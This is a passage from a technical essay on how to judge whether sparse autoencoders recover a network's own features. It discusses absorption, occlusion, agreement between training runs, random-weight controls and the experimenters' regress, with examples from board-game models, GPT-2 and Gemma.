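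Some of the groups also share a property that is not on the list of attributes. One latent responded to indirect objects whose names begin with "E". On ordinary web text, it was active just before words beginning with "E" and made the network more likely to predict them. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, but the latent seems to represent a first letter rather than a poorly separated set of names.

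### When one name hides the other

The queries of one name mover in layer 10 contain both the indirect object's name and the subject's name. The network uses both, since removing either from the queries changes the logit difference by about 0.5. But the SAEs had latents for most of the indirect objects and few of the subjects. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion.

To check that they hadn't just chosen poor settings, the researchers trained SAEs of four sizes with a wide range of penalties, for up to 6,000 passes through 100,000 prompts. The table shows the share of names that had a latent with an F1 score of at least 0.5, for the smallest and largest SAEs.

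| Strength of L1 penalty | IO names, 1,024 latents | IO names, 8,192 latents | S names, 1,024 latents | S names, 8,192 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 81% | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 63% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.04 | 4% | 54% | 0% | 0% |

An F1 score of 0.5 is a lenient standard. A latent that is active for exactly three equally common names has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.5 for each of them. The 85% could therefore include latents that respond to small groups of names. The result for subjects is more surprising under such a lenient standard, since even latents shared by a few names would have counted.

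The SAEs represented the indirect object's name in these queries much better than the subject's name. Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit would have suggested the opposite, because only the subject's name has a clear role in these queries in that account. The supervised vectors suggest that this head also gets the indirect object's name from two name movers in layer 9, and that the name lowers the head's attention to the indirect object.

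Makelov and colleagues suspected that the lengths of the vectors were partly responsible, because the supervised vectors for indirect objects are somewhat longer than those for subjects. A short calculation shows why length could matter. Suppose a vector of length *r* gets its own latent, with coefficient *c*. Its contribution to the loss is (*r* − *c*)² + λ*c*, which is lowest at *c* = *r* − λ/2. Compared with leaving the vector out, the latent then lowers the loss by

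$$\left(r - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

With λ = 1, the loss improves by 6.25 for a vector of length 3 but by only 4 for one of length 2.5, so a modest difference in length leads to a larger difference in improvement.

To test the idea, the researchers subtracted a fraction of the supervised vector for the indirect object from each activation and trained new SAEs on the edited activations. As they increased the fraction from 0 to 1, the SAEs had more latents for subjects and fewer for indirect objects. The edit hadn't strengthened the information about the subject, so the indirect object, the stronger attribute, had evidently been interfering with it.

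They then made artificial activations by adding two random vectors whose average lengths matched those of the two kinds of name. At an F1 threshold of 0.9, the SAEs found latents easily for the longer vectors and less easily for the shorter ones, but the difference shrank and eventually disappeared at lower thresholds. In the real head, the gap is large even at 0.5. Length therefore seems to contribute to occlusion, but it probably isn't the full explanation.

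### One attribute in many latents

The order of the names has only two values, but in the same queries the task SAEs split it across ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts that had the same order. The sets hardly overlapped, and Makelov and colleagues could find no clear meaning in them. They call this over-splitting. It doesn't seem to be just an accident of one training run, because SAEs trained with different random seeds or prompts had order latents that were more alike than expected by chance.

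A toy model shows that the training loss itself can favor such a solution. Each artificial activation is

$$\mathbf{x} = \pm\boldsymbol{\mu} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

where a fair coin decides the sign, **μ** has length 2, and **ε** is random noise of variance 1 in each of 100 dimensions. The data form two overlapping clouds, and one can tell which cloud a point came from more than 95% of the time. The obvious SAE for these data has two latents, one pointing along **μ** and the other along −**μ**.

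Makelov and colleagues searched for the best version of this two-latent SAE at each strength of the L1 penalty. They compared it with an SAE whose 1,000 latents had directions drawn at random from the two clouds. They tuned the random SAE's overall scale but didn't otherwise train it. It had a lower total loss at every penalty where the two-latent SAE was active on more than about 2% of the data. They estimated both losses for an unlimited supply of examples, so more training data wouldn't reverse the result. When they trained SAEs with many available latents on the toy data, those SAEs also learned to use many of the latents.

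This happens because most of the variation is unrelated to the sign. The average squared length of an activation is 104, of which 100 comes from the noise. Latents along ±**μ** can account for at most 5 of the 104, including the noise in that direction. The rest counts as error, so an SAE with more latents can lower its loss by fitting some of the variation within each cloud.

The toy model shows that over-splitting can be a better solution by the SAE's own standard, but not that this is why it happens in GPT-2 Small. When the order of the names is fixed, the real head's activations vary largely because the names vary, rather than because of unstructured noise. The researchers also point out that the SAE hasn't necessarily failed, since the best sparse description may not represent the order of the names separately.

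### Feature absorption

The names in IOI prompts vary independently of their order, but in ordinary language one feature often implies another. For example, if a word is "short", it also starts with "S". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, show that an SAE can lower its loss in such cases by switching off the latent for the general feature whenever the specific feature is present.

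Let **s** be the direction for "starts with S" and **w** the direction for the word "short", where **s** and **w** are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation on "short" is then **s** + **w**, and on other words that start with "S" it is **s**. An SAE with one latent for each feature must activate both on "short", so its sparsity penalty, the sum of the coefficients, is 2. Another SAE could have a latent with the direction (**s** + **w**)/√2 and activate only that one, with a coefficient of √2. The reconstruction is still exact, but the penalty is only 1.41.

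Suppose that 25% of inputs start with "S" and 5% are the word "short", which are the frequencies that Chanin and colleagues gave the corresponding features in a toy model. The average costs are:

- separate latents: 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30
- merged latent for "short": 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 ≈ 0.27

The average number of active latents also falls, from 0.30 to 0.25. The encoder can easily make the switch by having the "S" latent read the activation along **s** − **w**, which gives 1 on the other words and 0 on "short".

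Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the latent for "short" has absorbed the direction for "starts with S". It is hard to notice because the "S" latent in the example still has exactly the right decoder direction and perfect precision, and the words that activate it most strongly all start with "S". Its recall is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8, which gives an F1 score of 0.89.

They trained SAEs on artificial activations with four features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature as in the example, while the two unrelated features were unaffected. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

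The same thing happens in language models. Chanin and colleagues studied Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. One of these SAEs has a latent that detects words starting with "S" with an F1 score of 0.81 but does not activate on "short". Another latent activates on "short" and its variants. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the "S" direction as the main latent does.

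To see whether the network uses that contribution, the researchers asked it for the first letter of "short" and switched off one latent at a time. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the probe's direction from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The network had been getting the first letter from a latent that appeared to represent only the word "short".

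They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained themselves with an L1 penalty or a top-k rule. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latents do not activate at all and a single other latent has a much larger effect than the rest.

A feature can also be split without causing this problem. Another Gemma Scope SAE has one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Together they cover the letter well, and each is easy to interpret. With absorption, a latent that seems to have a simple meaning fails to activate on some inputs that fit that meaning. The chess latents for configurations of pieces could similarly keep latents for single pieces from activating on some boards where those pieces are present.

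Absorption is a particularly clear case because the artificial activations exactly satisfy the assumption behind SAEs. An SAE with the true directions would reconstruct these activations perfectly but have a higher loss than the one with absorption, so better training would move an SAE away from the true features. If a network builds its activations in the same way, an SAE can reach the lowest possible loss without recovering the network's own units.

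### Agreement between training runs

Another way to look for the network's units is to train several SAEs on the same activations, each from different random initial weights, and keep the latents they share. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs trained with different random seeds on a feedforward layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. Each SAE had 131,000 latents, and only 30% of those in one run had a counterpart in another. Paulo and Belrose saw similar disagreement in three language models and with several SAE designs. Top-k SAEs depended more on the seed than standard ones did, even at the same sparsity.

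In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares three designs at similar sparsity.

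| Design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their being active less often.

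Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but together they spanned much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many different sets of directions can describe the points in a plane about equally well, and the random seed affects which set an SAE learns. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent in a real network arises this way.

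Gerasimov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Patrick Leask and colleagues, who argue that latents are not canonical units because they change with the size of the SAE's dictionary. If a larger SAE replaces one latent with several more specific ones, neither version is obviously the network's own. According to Chanin and colleagues' results, a larger SAE may also make a general latent less reliable.

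Disagreement between runs is good evidence that at least some of the latents are not uniquely determined, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are the right ones. Agreement is still informative, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable latents fell sharply when they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. But standard SAEs, which had the most stable latents on GPT-2, were clearly worse than top-k SAEs at editing names and their order in the IOI test. And when absorption gives the lowest loss, SAEs trained from different seeds can all learn a latent for "starts with S" that does not activate on "short".

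## What a match is evidence for

Suppose an SAE has a latent that is active almost exactly when a knight is on f3. One researcher might conclude that the SAE works, because the network represents the positions of the pieces and the SAE has found one of them. Another might conclude that the network represents knights on f3, because an SAE has found this feature without any labels. Each researcher assumes what the other concludes.

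### Two arguments from the same match

Call an SAE sound if its latents correspond to the units in which the network stores information. The argument in favor of the SAE has three premises:

1. The property is one of the network's units.
2. A sound SAE would probably have a latent that matches this unit.
3. This SAE has such a latent.

Karvonen and colleagues argue, roughly, that an SAE is probably sound if it finds features the network seems to use. They infer from the networks' legal moves and from earlier probing that the networks model the board, then judge each SAE by how much of the board it finds. Makelov and colleagues question the premise that the network uses these features, pointing out that concepts such as the contents of a square are meaningful to people but may not correspond to the network's computations.

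Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because an SAE that had not found the network's units might also have a matching latent. The argument needs a fourth premise, that such an SAE would be unlikely to produce the match.

The reverse argument is shorter:

1. The SAE is sound.
2. One of its latents matches the property.

The conclusion drawn from a match is that the property is one of the network's units. This follows if every latent of a sound SAE is a unit and the match is exact, but the first condition is a very strong assumption. If only most latents are units, the conclusion is probable rather than certain.

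The same result can fit either argument. For example, Karvonen and colleagues report that their interpretable latents usually describe the board relative to the player to move, as the successful linear probes do. This could count in favor of the SAEs, which arrived at the relative description without labels, or in favor of the relative description, which a second method now supports. But it would be circular to conclude from the match that the SAE is sound, and then from its soundness that the property is a unit, because the first step already assumes that the property is a unit.

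### The experimenters' regress

Sociologists and philosophers of science have debated a similar circle in physics. The sociologist Harry Collins described it in *Changing Order* (1985), using the early search for gravitational waves. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether detectable waves reach the Earth. But a good detector is one that gives the correct result, and nobody yet knew whether that meant detecting waves or detecting nothing. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. In his view, no formal test can break the circle, and scientists settle such disputes through negotiation, influenced partly by their interests and careers.

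The dispute was over the physicist Joseph Weber's report of waves that six other experiments failed to find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their own detectors and detected them. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. Testing an instrument with a substitute signal is called calibration. The philosopher Allan Franklin defends it as a way out of the circle in *How to Avoid the Experimenters’ Regress* (1999).

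Collins replied that calibration need not have ended the dispute, because one could always question whether the substitute resembles a gravitational wave closely enough, and added that he never claimed Weber's critics were irrational. The philosopher Nora Mills Boyd takes a middle position in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*. She argues that calibration avoids circularity by using a signal other than the one the experiment is looking for. It does rest on earlier assumptions, but researchers adopt these tentatively and can revise them when results go against them.

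SAEs can be tested on artificial activations built from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. To favor the SAEs, they gave them exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

When the features were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. One of the three was BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs rather than on each input. It had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to happen in real networks, the top-k SAE recovered 43% and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%.

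The recovered features were almost all among the most common, so these last figures may look worse than they are. Under the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. But a researcher who named a rare feature in advance would usually have found no latent for it.

Collins's objection applies here too, because real features may not resemble the planted ones. Korznikov and colleagues' features, for instance, occur independently of one another, unlike pieces on a chessboard. Board-game networks are a more realistic substitute, but their contents are less certain. The evidence that they use the board comes from probes and edits that involve no SAE, so using it to test SAEs isn't circular. It is much weaker evidence on whether single squares are the network's units.

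If an SAE scores well on a list of known properties, researchers have reason to take its other latents seriously, including those that match nothing on the list. Huben's Othello SAE had a latent that seemed to represent a line of discs, but the SAE did poorly on his list of properties, so there was little reason to trust that latent.

### How one match affects both claims

A match can support both the claim that the SAE is sound and the claim that the property is a unit without circularity, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that each claim independently has a 0.5 chance of being true, and that the chance of a match is 0.9 if both are true. In the other three cases, at least one claim is false, so any match would be a false match. Suppose that the chance of a false match is the same in all three.

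| SAE is sound | Property is a unit | Prior probability | Times chance of match, if 10% of other cases match | Times chance of match, if 60% of other cases match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Yes | No | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| No | Yes | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| No | No | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.300 | 0.675 |

With a false-match rate of 10%, the probability that the SAE is sound after a match is (0.225 + 0.025)/0.300, or about 0.83. The table is symmetrical, so the probability that the property is a unit is also 0.83. With a false-match rate of 60%, both rise only to 0.375/0.675, or about 0.56. If *q* is the false-match rate, the general formula is

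$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.225 + 0.25\,q}{0.225 + 0.75\,q}$$

At a rate of 0.9 the match tells us nothing, and both probabilities stay at 0.5.

The two claims are initially independent, but the match makes them dependent. Suppose the false-match rate is 10%, and someone later proves that the property isn't one of the network's units. The probability that the SAE is sound then falls from 0.83 back to 0.5, because the match must have been false. If someone instead proves that the property is a unit, the probability rises to 0.9. Using the same match again, first as evidence for the SAE and then for the property, would raise both probabilities to about 0.98 without any new evidence.

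Further matches strengthen the evidence if they are independent. At a false-match rate of 10%, each match with a new property multiplies the odds that the SAE is sound by 5. At 60%, each match multiplies them by only 1.25, so it takes eight matches to outweigh one at the 10% rate. Karvonen and colleagues' 768 chess properties can't count as 768 independent tests, because a latent that responds to something simple, such as how far the game has gone, can partly match many of them.

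The single false-match rate is a simplification, because a false match can arise in two ways. An SAE might have a matching latent because the property is easy to read from the input, even though the network has learned nothing about it. Researchers have tested this possibility by removing what the network learned. Or the network might represent the property, and an SAE with poor directions might still have a latent that happens to be active at the right times. To test this, researchers have removed part of what the SAE learned.

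### Scores on untrained networks

Karvonen and colleagues also trained SAEs on copies of the board-game networks with random weights. These copies have learned nothing, so no latent in their SAEs can match a learned unit. The last column of the table applies Garg's measure for probes to coverage. It is the difference between the trained-network and random-weights SAE scores, divided by the largest difference possible, which is 1 minus the random-weights score.

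| Property | Coverage, random weights | Coverage, trained network | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 0.13 | 1.00 | 100% |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.06 | 0.90 | 89% |
| The player can still castle | 0.65 | 0.82 | 49% |
| The player has a queen | 0.93 | 0.96 | 43% |
| Chess pieces on squares | 0.11 | 0.48 | 42% |
| Othello discs on squares | 0.27 | 0.52 | 34% |
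| The opponent threatens a given square | 0.60 | 0.71 | 28% |
| There is a pin | 0.25 | 0.33 | 11% |
| The player can give check | 0.52 | 0.54 | 4% |

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that SAEs do very poorly on random weights, so their scores on the trained networks must come from structure the networks learned. This is convincing for pieces on squares and even more so for board reconstruction, where the random-weights score in chess is 0.01. But it doesn't hold for several of the strategic properties. For example, a latent reaches an F1 score of 0.96 for "the player has a queen", but an untrained network already yields 0.93. The 43% in the last column is also very uncertain because it is based on a difference of only 0.03.

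Karvonen and colleagues explain that SAEs trained on a network with random weights can score high on properties that correlate with the move number or with patterns in the notation. For example, players usually still have their queens early in the game, and castling, which each player can do only once, has its own symbols in the transcript. A random network preserves enough information about the text for an SAE to pick up such regularities.

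The score for check is 0.13 in the random network and 1.00 in the trained one, so the match depends on training. But the latents for check mostly depend on the plus sign in the transcript, which the trained network had learned to carry forward. A random network does this badly. Comparing with a random network can therefore rule out a match that needs no learning, but not a match with something learned that merely accompanies the property, such as the plus sign.

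The choice of which squares to score matters just as much. Karvonen and colleagues don't score pieces that are still on their starting squares, because these can be guessed from a character's position in the transcript. A latent that is active only in the first few moves predicts a white rook on a1 with very high precision, even if the network doesn't represent where any piece is. They tested an SAE trained on the chess network's activations after the first layer, where probes find very little information about the board. Its reconstruction score was 0.01 when they left those pieces out and 0.52 when they included them. The same change moved the linear probe's score on the sixth layer only from 0.98 to 0.99, so a researcher looking only at the probe would hardly have noticed the problem.

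In language models, a network with random weights can be much harder to tell from a trained one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. They named no properties in advance. Instead, another language model read passages that activated a latent and described what the latent seemed to respond to. The researchers then tested how well a model could use the description to tell which marked words activated the latent.

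In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Both were far above the near-chance scores of a control in which each word received a new random vector every time it appeared. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained and random networks that the interpretability scores didn't reflect. In the random networks, latents tended to respond to one word or a few, even in late layers, while latents in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues therefore don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks.

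One possible explanation is that the text itself is already made of sparse features, and random weights preserve them. If an input vector is **x** = *D***z**, where only a few entries of **z** are not zero, then multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

Multiplying a sum of a few directions by a matrix gives another sum of a few directions with the same coefficients. Transformer layers do more than multiply by matrices, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random layers with ReLU can also preserve sparse structure or even add to it. An SAE that finds these features has described the activations correctly, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network learned them.

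This may also explain why the random-network control works better for pieces on squares. Heap and colleagues point out that a concept in language is often rare and closely tied to particular words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be sparse. The contents of a square also depend on the whole sequence of moves. A random network can preserve the fact that a knight moved to f3, but an SAE can't easily recover from this whether the knight is still there.

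### Base rates and the search for the best latent

Some false matches need no information about the input at all. A latent that is always on has a recall of 1 for every property, and its precision is the share of positions that have the property. If that share is *p*, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times p \times 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

If a property holds in a fraction *p* of positions, a latent that is always on gets an F1 score of 2*p*/(1 + *p*) for it. This is 0.18 for a property that holds in 10% of positions and 0.67 for one that holds in half of them. A latent that is on for a random fraction *r* of positions scores 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*), so its score rises the more often it is on.

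*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that several studies of language models have found such latents, active on more than 10% or even 50% of tokens. Base rates may also explain an odd result in Karvonen and colleagues' control. For "the player can give check", a linear probe on the random network had an F1 score of only 0.19, but the best latent scored 0.52. A probe with little information will mostly predict the more common answer, which gives it a low recall if that answer is "no". A latent that is always on would score 0.52 if the player could give check in about 35% of positions.

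Comparing an SAE with one trained on a network with random weights removes this advantage only if the second SAE also has an always-on latent. In Othello it apparently doesn't, since an always-on latent would score about 0.4 and the best SAE on random weights reached only 0.27. The SAE on the trained network closes 34% of the gap between 0.27 and 1, but only about 20% of the gap between 0.4 and 1. Researchers should therefore compute both baselines and use the higher one.

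Searching for the best latent also makes false matches more likely. Coverage takes the highest score among thousands of latents, each tested at ten thresholds. Suppose an irrelevant latent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing as a match for a given property. If the latents are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 34% for an SAE with 4,096 latents and 56% for one with 8,192.

Particle physicists faced the same problem in the 1960s, when they looked for new particles as bumps in graphs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they used to accept a bump that would occur by chance in 0.27% of cases, but later tightened the standard to 0.0064% because they were plotting so many graphs each year that some would probably show a bump by chance. A search of a thousand independent places would produce about three false bumps under the old standard, while fewer than one in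 ten such searches would produce any under the new one.

Testing the chosen latents on new games, as board reconstruction does, removes matches due to luck in the first sample. It doesn't remove matches due to a stable correlation, since early positions will have rooks on their starting squares in the new games too. A random-weights control deals with both problems if the SAEs have the same number of latents and the researchers try as many of them. The scores for the trained networks are the best of hundreds, so a smaller search on random weights would make the baseline too low.

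### Autoencoders with random parts

The controls so far change the network and leave the SAE free to learn. Another control keeps the trained network but stops the SAE from learning its directions. In the IOI test, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. Edits with these SAEs were significantly worse than edits with ordinary task SAEs, so learned directions contribute to successful editing.

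Korznikov and colleagues tried the same idea on a much larger scale, with SAEs of 73,728 latents trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. They made three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions, and the SAE learns only when to activate them.
- The frozen encoder keeps random weights for deciding which inputs activate a latent, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.
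- The soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

The soft-frozen version scored about as well as fully trained SAEs on every measure: 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept from a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

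However, the soft-frozen SAE can still learn a great deal about the network's directions, so its good scores are weaker evidence against the measures than the scores of the fully frozen versions. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting value. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activation space usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, and even the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given feature.

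With a fully frozen decoder, the results depend on the test. One test measures whether an edit can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The score on this test fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Korznikov and colleagues also trained a classifier on the activation of the single latent that best distinguished a concept. At one level of sparsity, the classifier scored 0.70 with both the frozen-decoder SAE and the fully trained one, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

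Coverage is much closer to the second test than to the first. It depends only on when a latent is active, not on the latent's direction, so an SAE could have good coverage of the board without finding the directions the network uses. Accurate edits are better evidence about directions, particularly when they can change only two latents, as in the IOI test. Korznikov and colleagues' editing test trains a selection over all the latents and sets no such limit, which may be why random directions do better there than in Makelov and colleagues' experiment.

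### Methods that share an assumption

An SAE's agreement with a linear probe or a supervised dictionary would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent. The philosopher Ian Hacking made this argument about microscopes. When biologists see the same pattern of dots in a cell through optical, fluorescence and electron microscopes, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if all three had produced the same error, because they work on different physical principles.

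SAEs, linear probes and supervised dictionaries all look for features along fixed directions, and Makelov and colleagues say that the hypothesis of linear features behind SAEs also motivates their dictionary. A match between these methods is therefore less independent confirmation than a match between an optical and an electron microscope.

The shared assumption also affects which properties researchers test. Makelov and colleagues prove that if no linear method can detect an attribute, its supervised vectors shrink to zero with unlimited data. If GPT-2 Small stored the order of the names in a purely nonlinear way, the supervised dictionary would provide nothing to compare an SAE with on that attribute. Similarly, if a linear probe can't detect a chess property, researchers have good reason not to blame the SAE for missing it. The properties left for comparison are those on which linear methods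 are most likely to agree.

In the probability example, a shared error would raise the chance of a match when both claims are false. Suppose this chance is 50%, while the chance of a match when only one claim is true remains 10%. A match then raises the probability of each claim to 0.63, compared with 0.83 without the shared error.

SAEs and linear probes can disagree even though both assume that features are linear directions. Huben's SAE missed most of the properties that his probes could read from the same activations. Experiments have also supported the assumption, since edits along linear directions changed Othello-GPT's moves as the rules require. Li and colleagues' edits used nonlinear probes, so the evidence that the network uses its representation of the board does not depend on linear methods.

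For IOI, Makelov and colleagues provide evidence that comes closer to showing that the attributes are units. They split the attention scores inside the circuit into contributions from pairs of supervised vectors. Many contributions were close to zero, and the few large ones were those Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit predicts. The analysis still assumes linear features, but its result would be surprising if the attributes had little to do with how the heads compute. This supports the first premise of the argument for the SAE without using any SAE.

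### Validating one autoencoder and ranking several

To validate an SAE, we need to know how high it would score if it were unsound, but to rank several SAEs we need only a score that tends to be higher for better ones. If base rates add 0.1 to the coverage of every SAE, the order stays the same. The properties don't have to be the network's units either, as long as SAEs that come closer to the units also tend to match the properties better. Karvonen and colleagues mainly use coverage to rank SAEs, since they compare training methods and don't claim that a coverage of 0.5 makes an SAE sound.

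Comparing SAEs by their matches is fair only if the errors affect all of them about equally, which is not always the case. An SAE with more latents has more chances of a false match, and one with many latents that are on most of the time gains more from base rates. A list of single squares also favors an SAE that separates squares over one that has found the lines of discs that the network may use to choose its moves.

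A measure used to rank SAEs should at least score a trained SAE above one that could not learn properly. Korznikov and colleagues' editing score does not do this at one level of sparsity, where the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.78, higher than the fully trained one. The share of variance explained is not much better for ranking SAEs. In their experiment with planted features of varying frequency, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but the top-k SAE recovered roughly five times as many features as the others.

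Top-k SAEs also gave the best overall results when Makelov and colleagues edited names and their order in IOI prompts. The two tests use different data and measure different things, so their agreement is better evidence for this ranking than either result alone. It doesn't show how the designs would compare on another network. A fair comparison on the board-game models would need a separate baseline for each design, from SAEs of the same size trained on a model with random weights.

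## What a mismatch counts against

Huben's Othello SAE had no good latent for most of the square contents that his linear probes could read. The SAE may have been poor, the network may not store the board square by square, or the score may have missed latents that represent squares. We can't tell which from this result alone.

### What a failed match rules out

Researchers expect a match only if they make three assumptions together:

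1. The property is one of the network's units.
2. The SAE is sound, so it has a latent for that unit.
3. The score can recognize such a latent.

If no match appears, at least one of these is probably false, but the failure doesn't show which. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). Physicists derive a prediction from a group of hypotheses, including some about their instruments, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of them is wrong.

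How much a mismatch lowers the probability of each assumption depends on how probable it was beforehand. In the earlier example, the chance of a match was 0.9 if the property is a unit and the SAE is sound, and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose the same chances apply, and that probes and edits have already made it 0.9 probable that the property is a unit, while the probability that the SAE is sound starts at 0.5.

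| SAE is sound | Property is a unit | Prior probability | Chance of no match | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| No | Yes | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 |
| Yes | No | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| No | No | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0.540 |

After the failure, the probability that the property is a unit is (0.045 + 0.405)/0.540, or about 0.83. The probability that the SAE is sound is (0.045 + 0.045)/0.540, or about 0.17. The failure counts almost entirely against the SAE because its soundness was the weaker assumption.

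Someone who starts with a probability of 0.3 for the property and 0.7 for the SAE would blame the list of properties, because the same failure lowers those probabilities to about 0.14 and 0.63. Two researchers can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same result without either reasoning incorrectly.

Later evidence about the property also changes the probability that the SAE is sound. In the table's example, proof that the property is a unit would lower that probability further, from 0.17 to 0.10. Proof that it isn't a unit would raise the probability back to 0.5, since even a sound SAE would have had no such unit to find.

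Failing an easy test can still count heavily against an SAE. With a false-match rate of 60% instead of 10%, a match would raise confidence in the SAE only from 0.5 to 0.59, but a failure would lower it to 0.25. Repeated failures add less evidence than they seem to, because they may share a cause. For example, Huben's SAE could have missed many squares because its latents represented lines of discs.

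### Five explanations and their tests

Researchers can make progress on Duhem's problem when the possible explanations predict different results in further tests. Zhang chose a small Othello network partly for this reason. Zhang argues that with a large language model, nobody can tell whether a sparse model misses some behavior because its architecture is wrong, it had too little training, or the language model's representations aren't sparse. Testing these alternatives is practical on a small network.

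| Possible explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training went badly | Retrain with other designs, settings and amounts of data | Matches appear as the SAE improves |
| The training objective prefers another description | Build an SAE with the hypothesized features and compare its loss with the trained one's | The trained SAE has the lower loss |
| The network doesn't use the property at that layer | Edit the activations along the probe's direction, and try other layers | The edit works at another layer but not at this one |
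| The list describes the property in the wrong terms | Restate the property, then repeat the probe and the edit | The restated property fits the network better |
| The score is too strict | Fit a probe that can use only a few latents | A few latents together identify the property |

Poor training explains part of Huben's result. A reader inferred from his curves that his SAE might be substantially undertrained, and suggested 10 or even 100 times as much data. Changing the design, layer and training method raised the number of matches, but the best result still left three quarters of the listed features unmatched.

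Researchers can often detect a bad SAE before they look for any matches. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on the output of each attention layer of GPT-2 Small, then put the reconstructions into the model on IOI prompts. The SAEs for layers 1 to 6 (counting from 0) preserved the logit difference, while those for layers 0, 7 and 8 reduced it noticeably. In the last layers the logit difference rose, but the model's predictions as a whole changed so much that the researchers think these SAEs also did damage. If the layer 9 SAE had no latent for some name, it would be reasonable to look for the fault in the SAE first. Kissane and colleagues suspect that late layers need a separate latent for each of many names, and that each name is too rare for the SAE to learn well.

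A good reconstruction doesn't rule out the other explanations, because different dictionaries can keep the same information. Zhang's SAEs preserve the network's accuracy almost perfectly, so they have evidently kept the information the network needs, but training may have produced a dictionary that differs from the network's own. Zhang therefore goes a little too far in concluding that any latents that remain unexplained reflect the network's representations rather than poor training.

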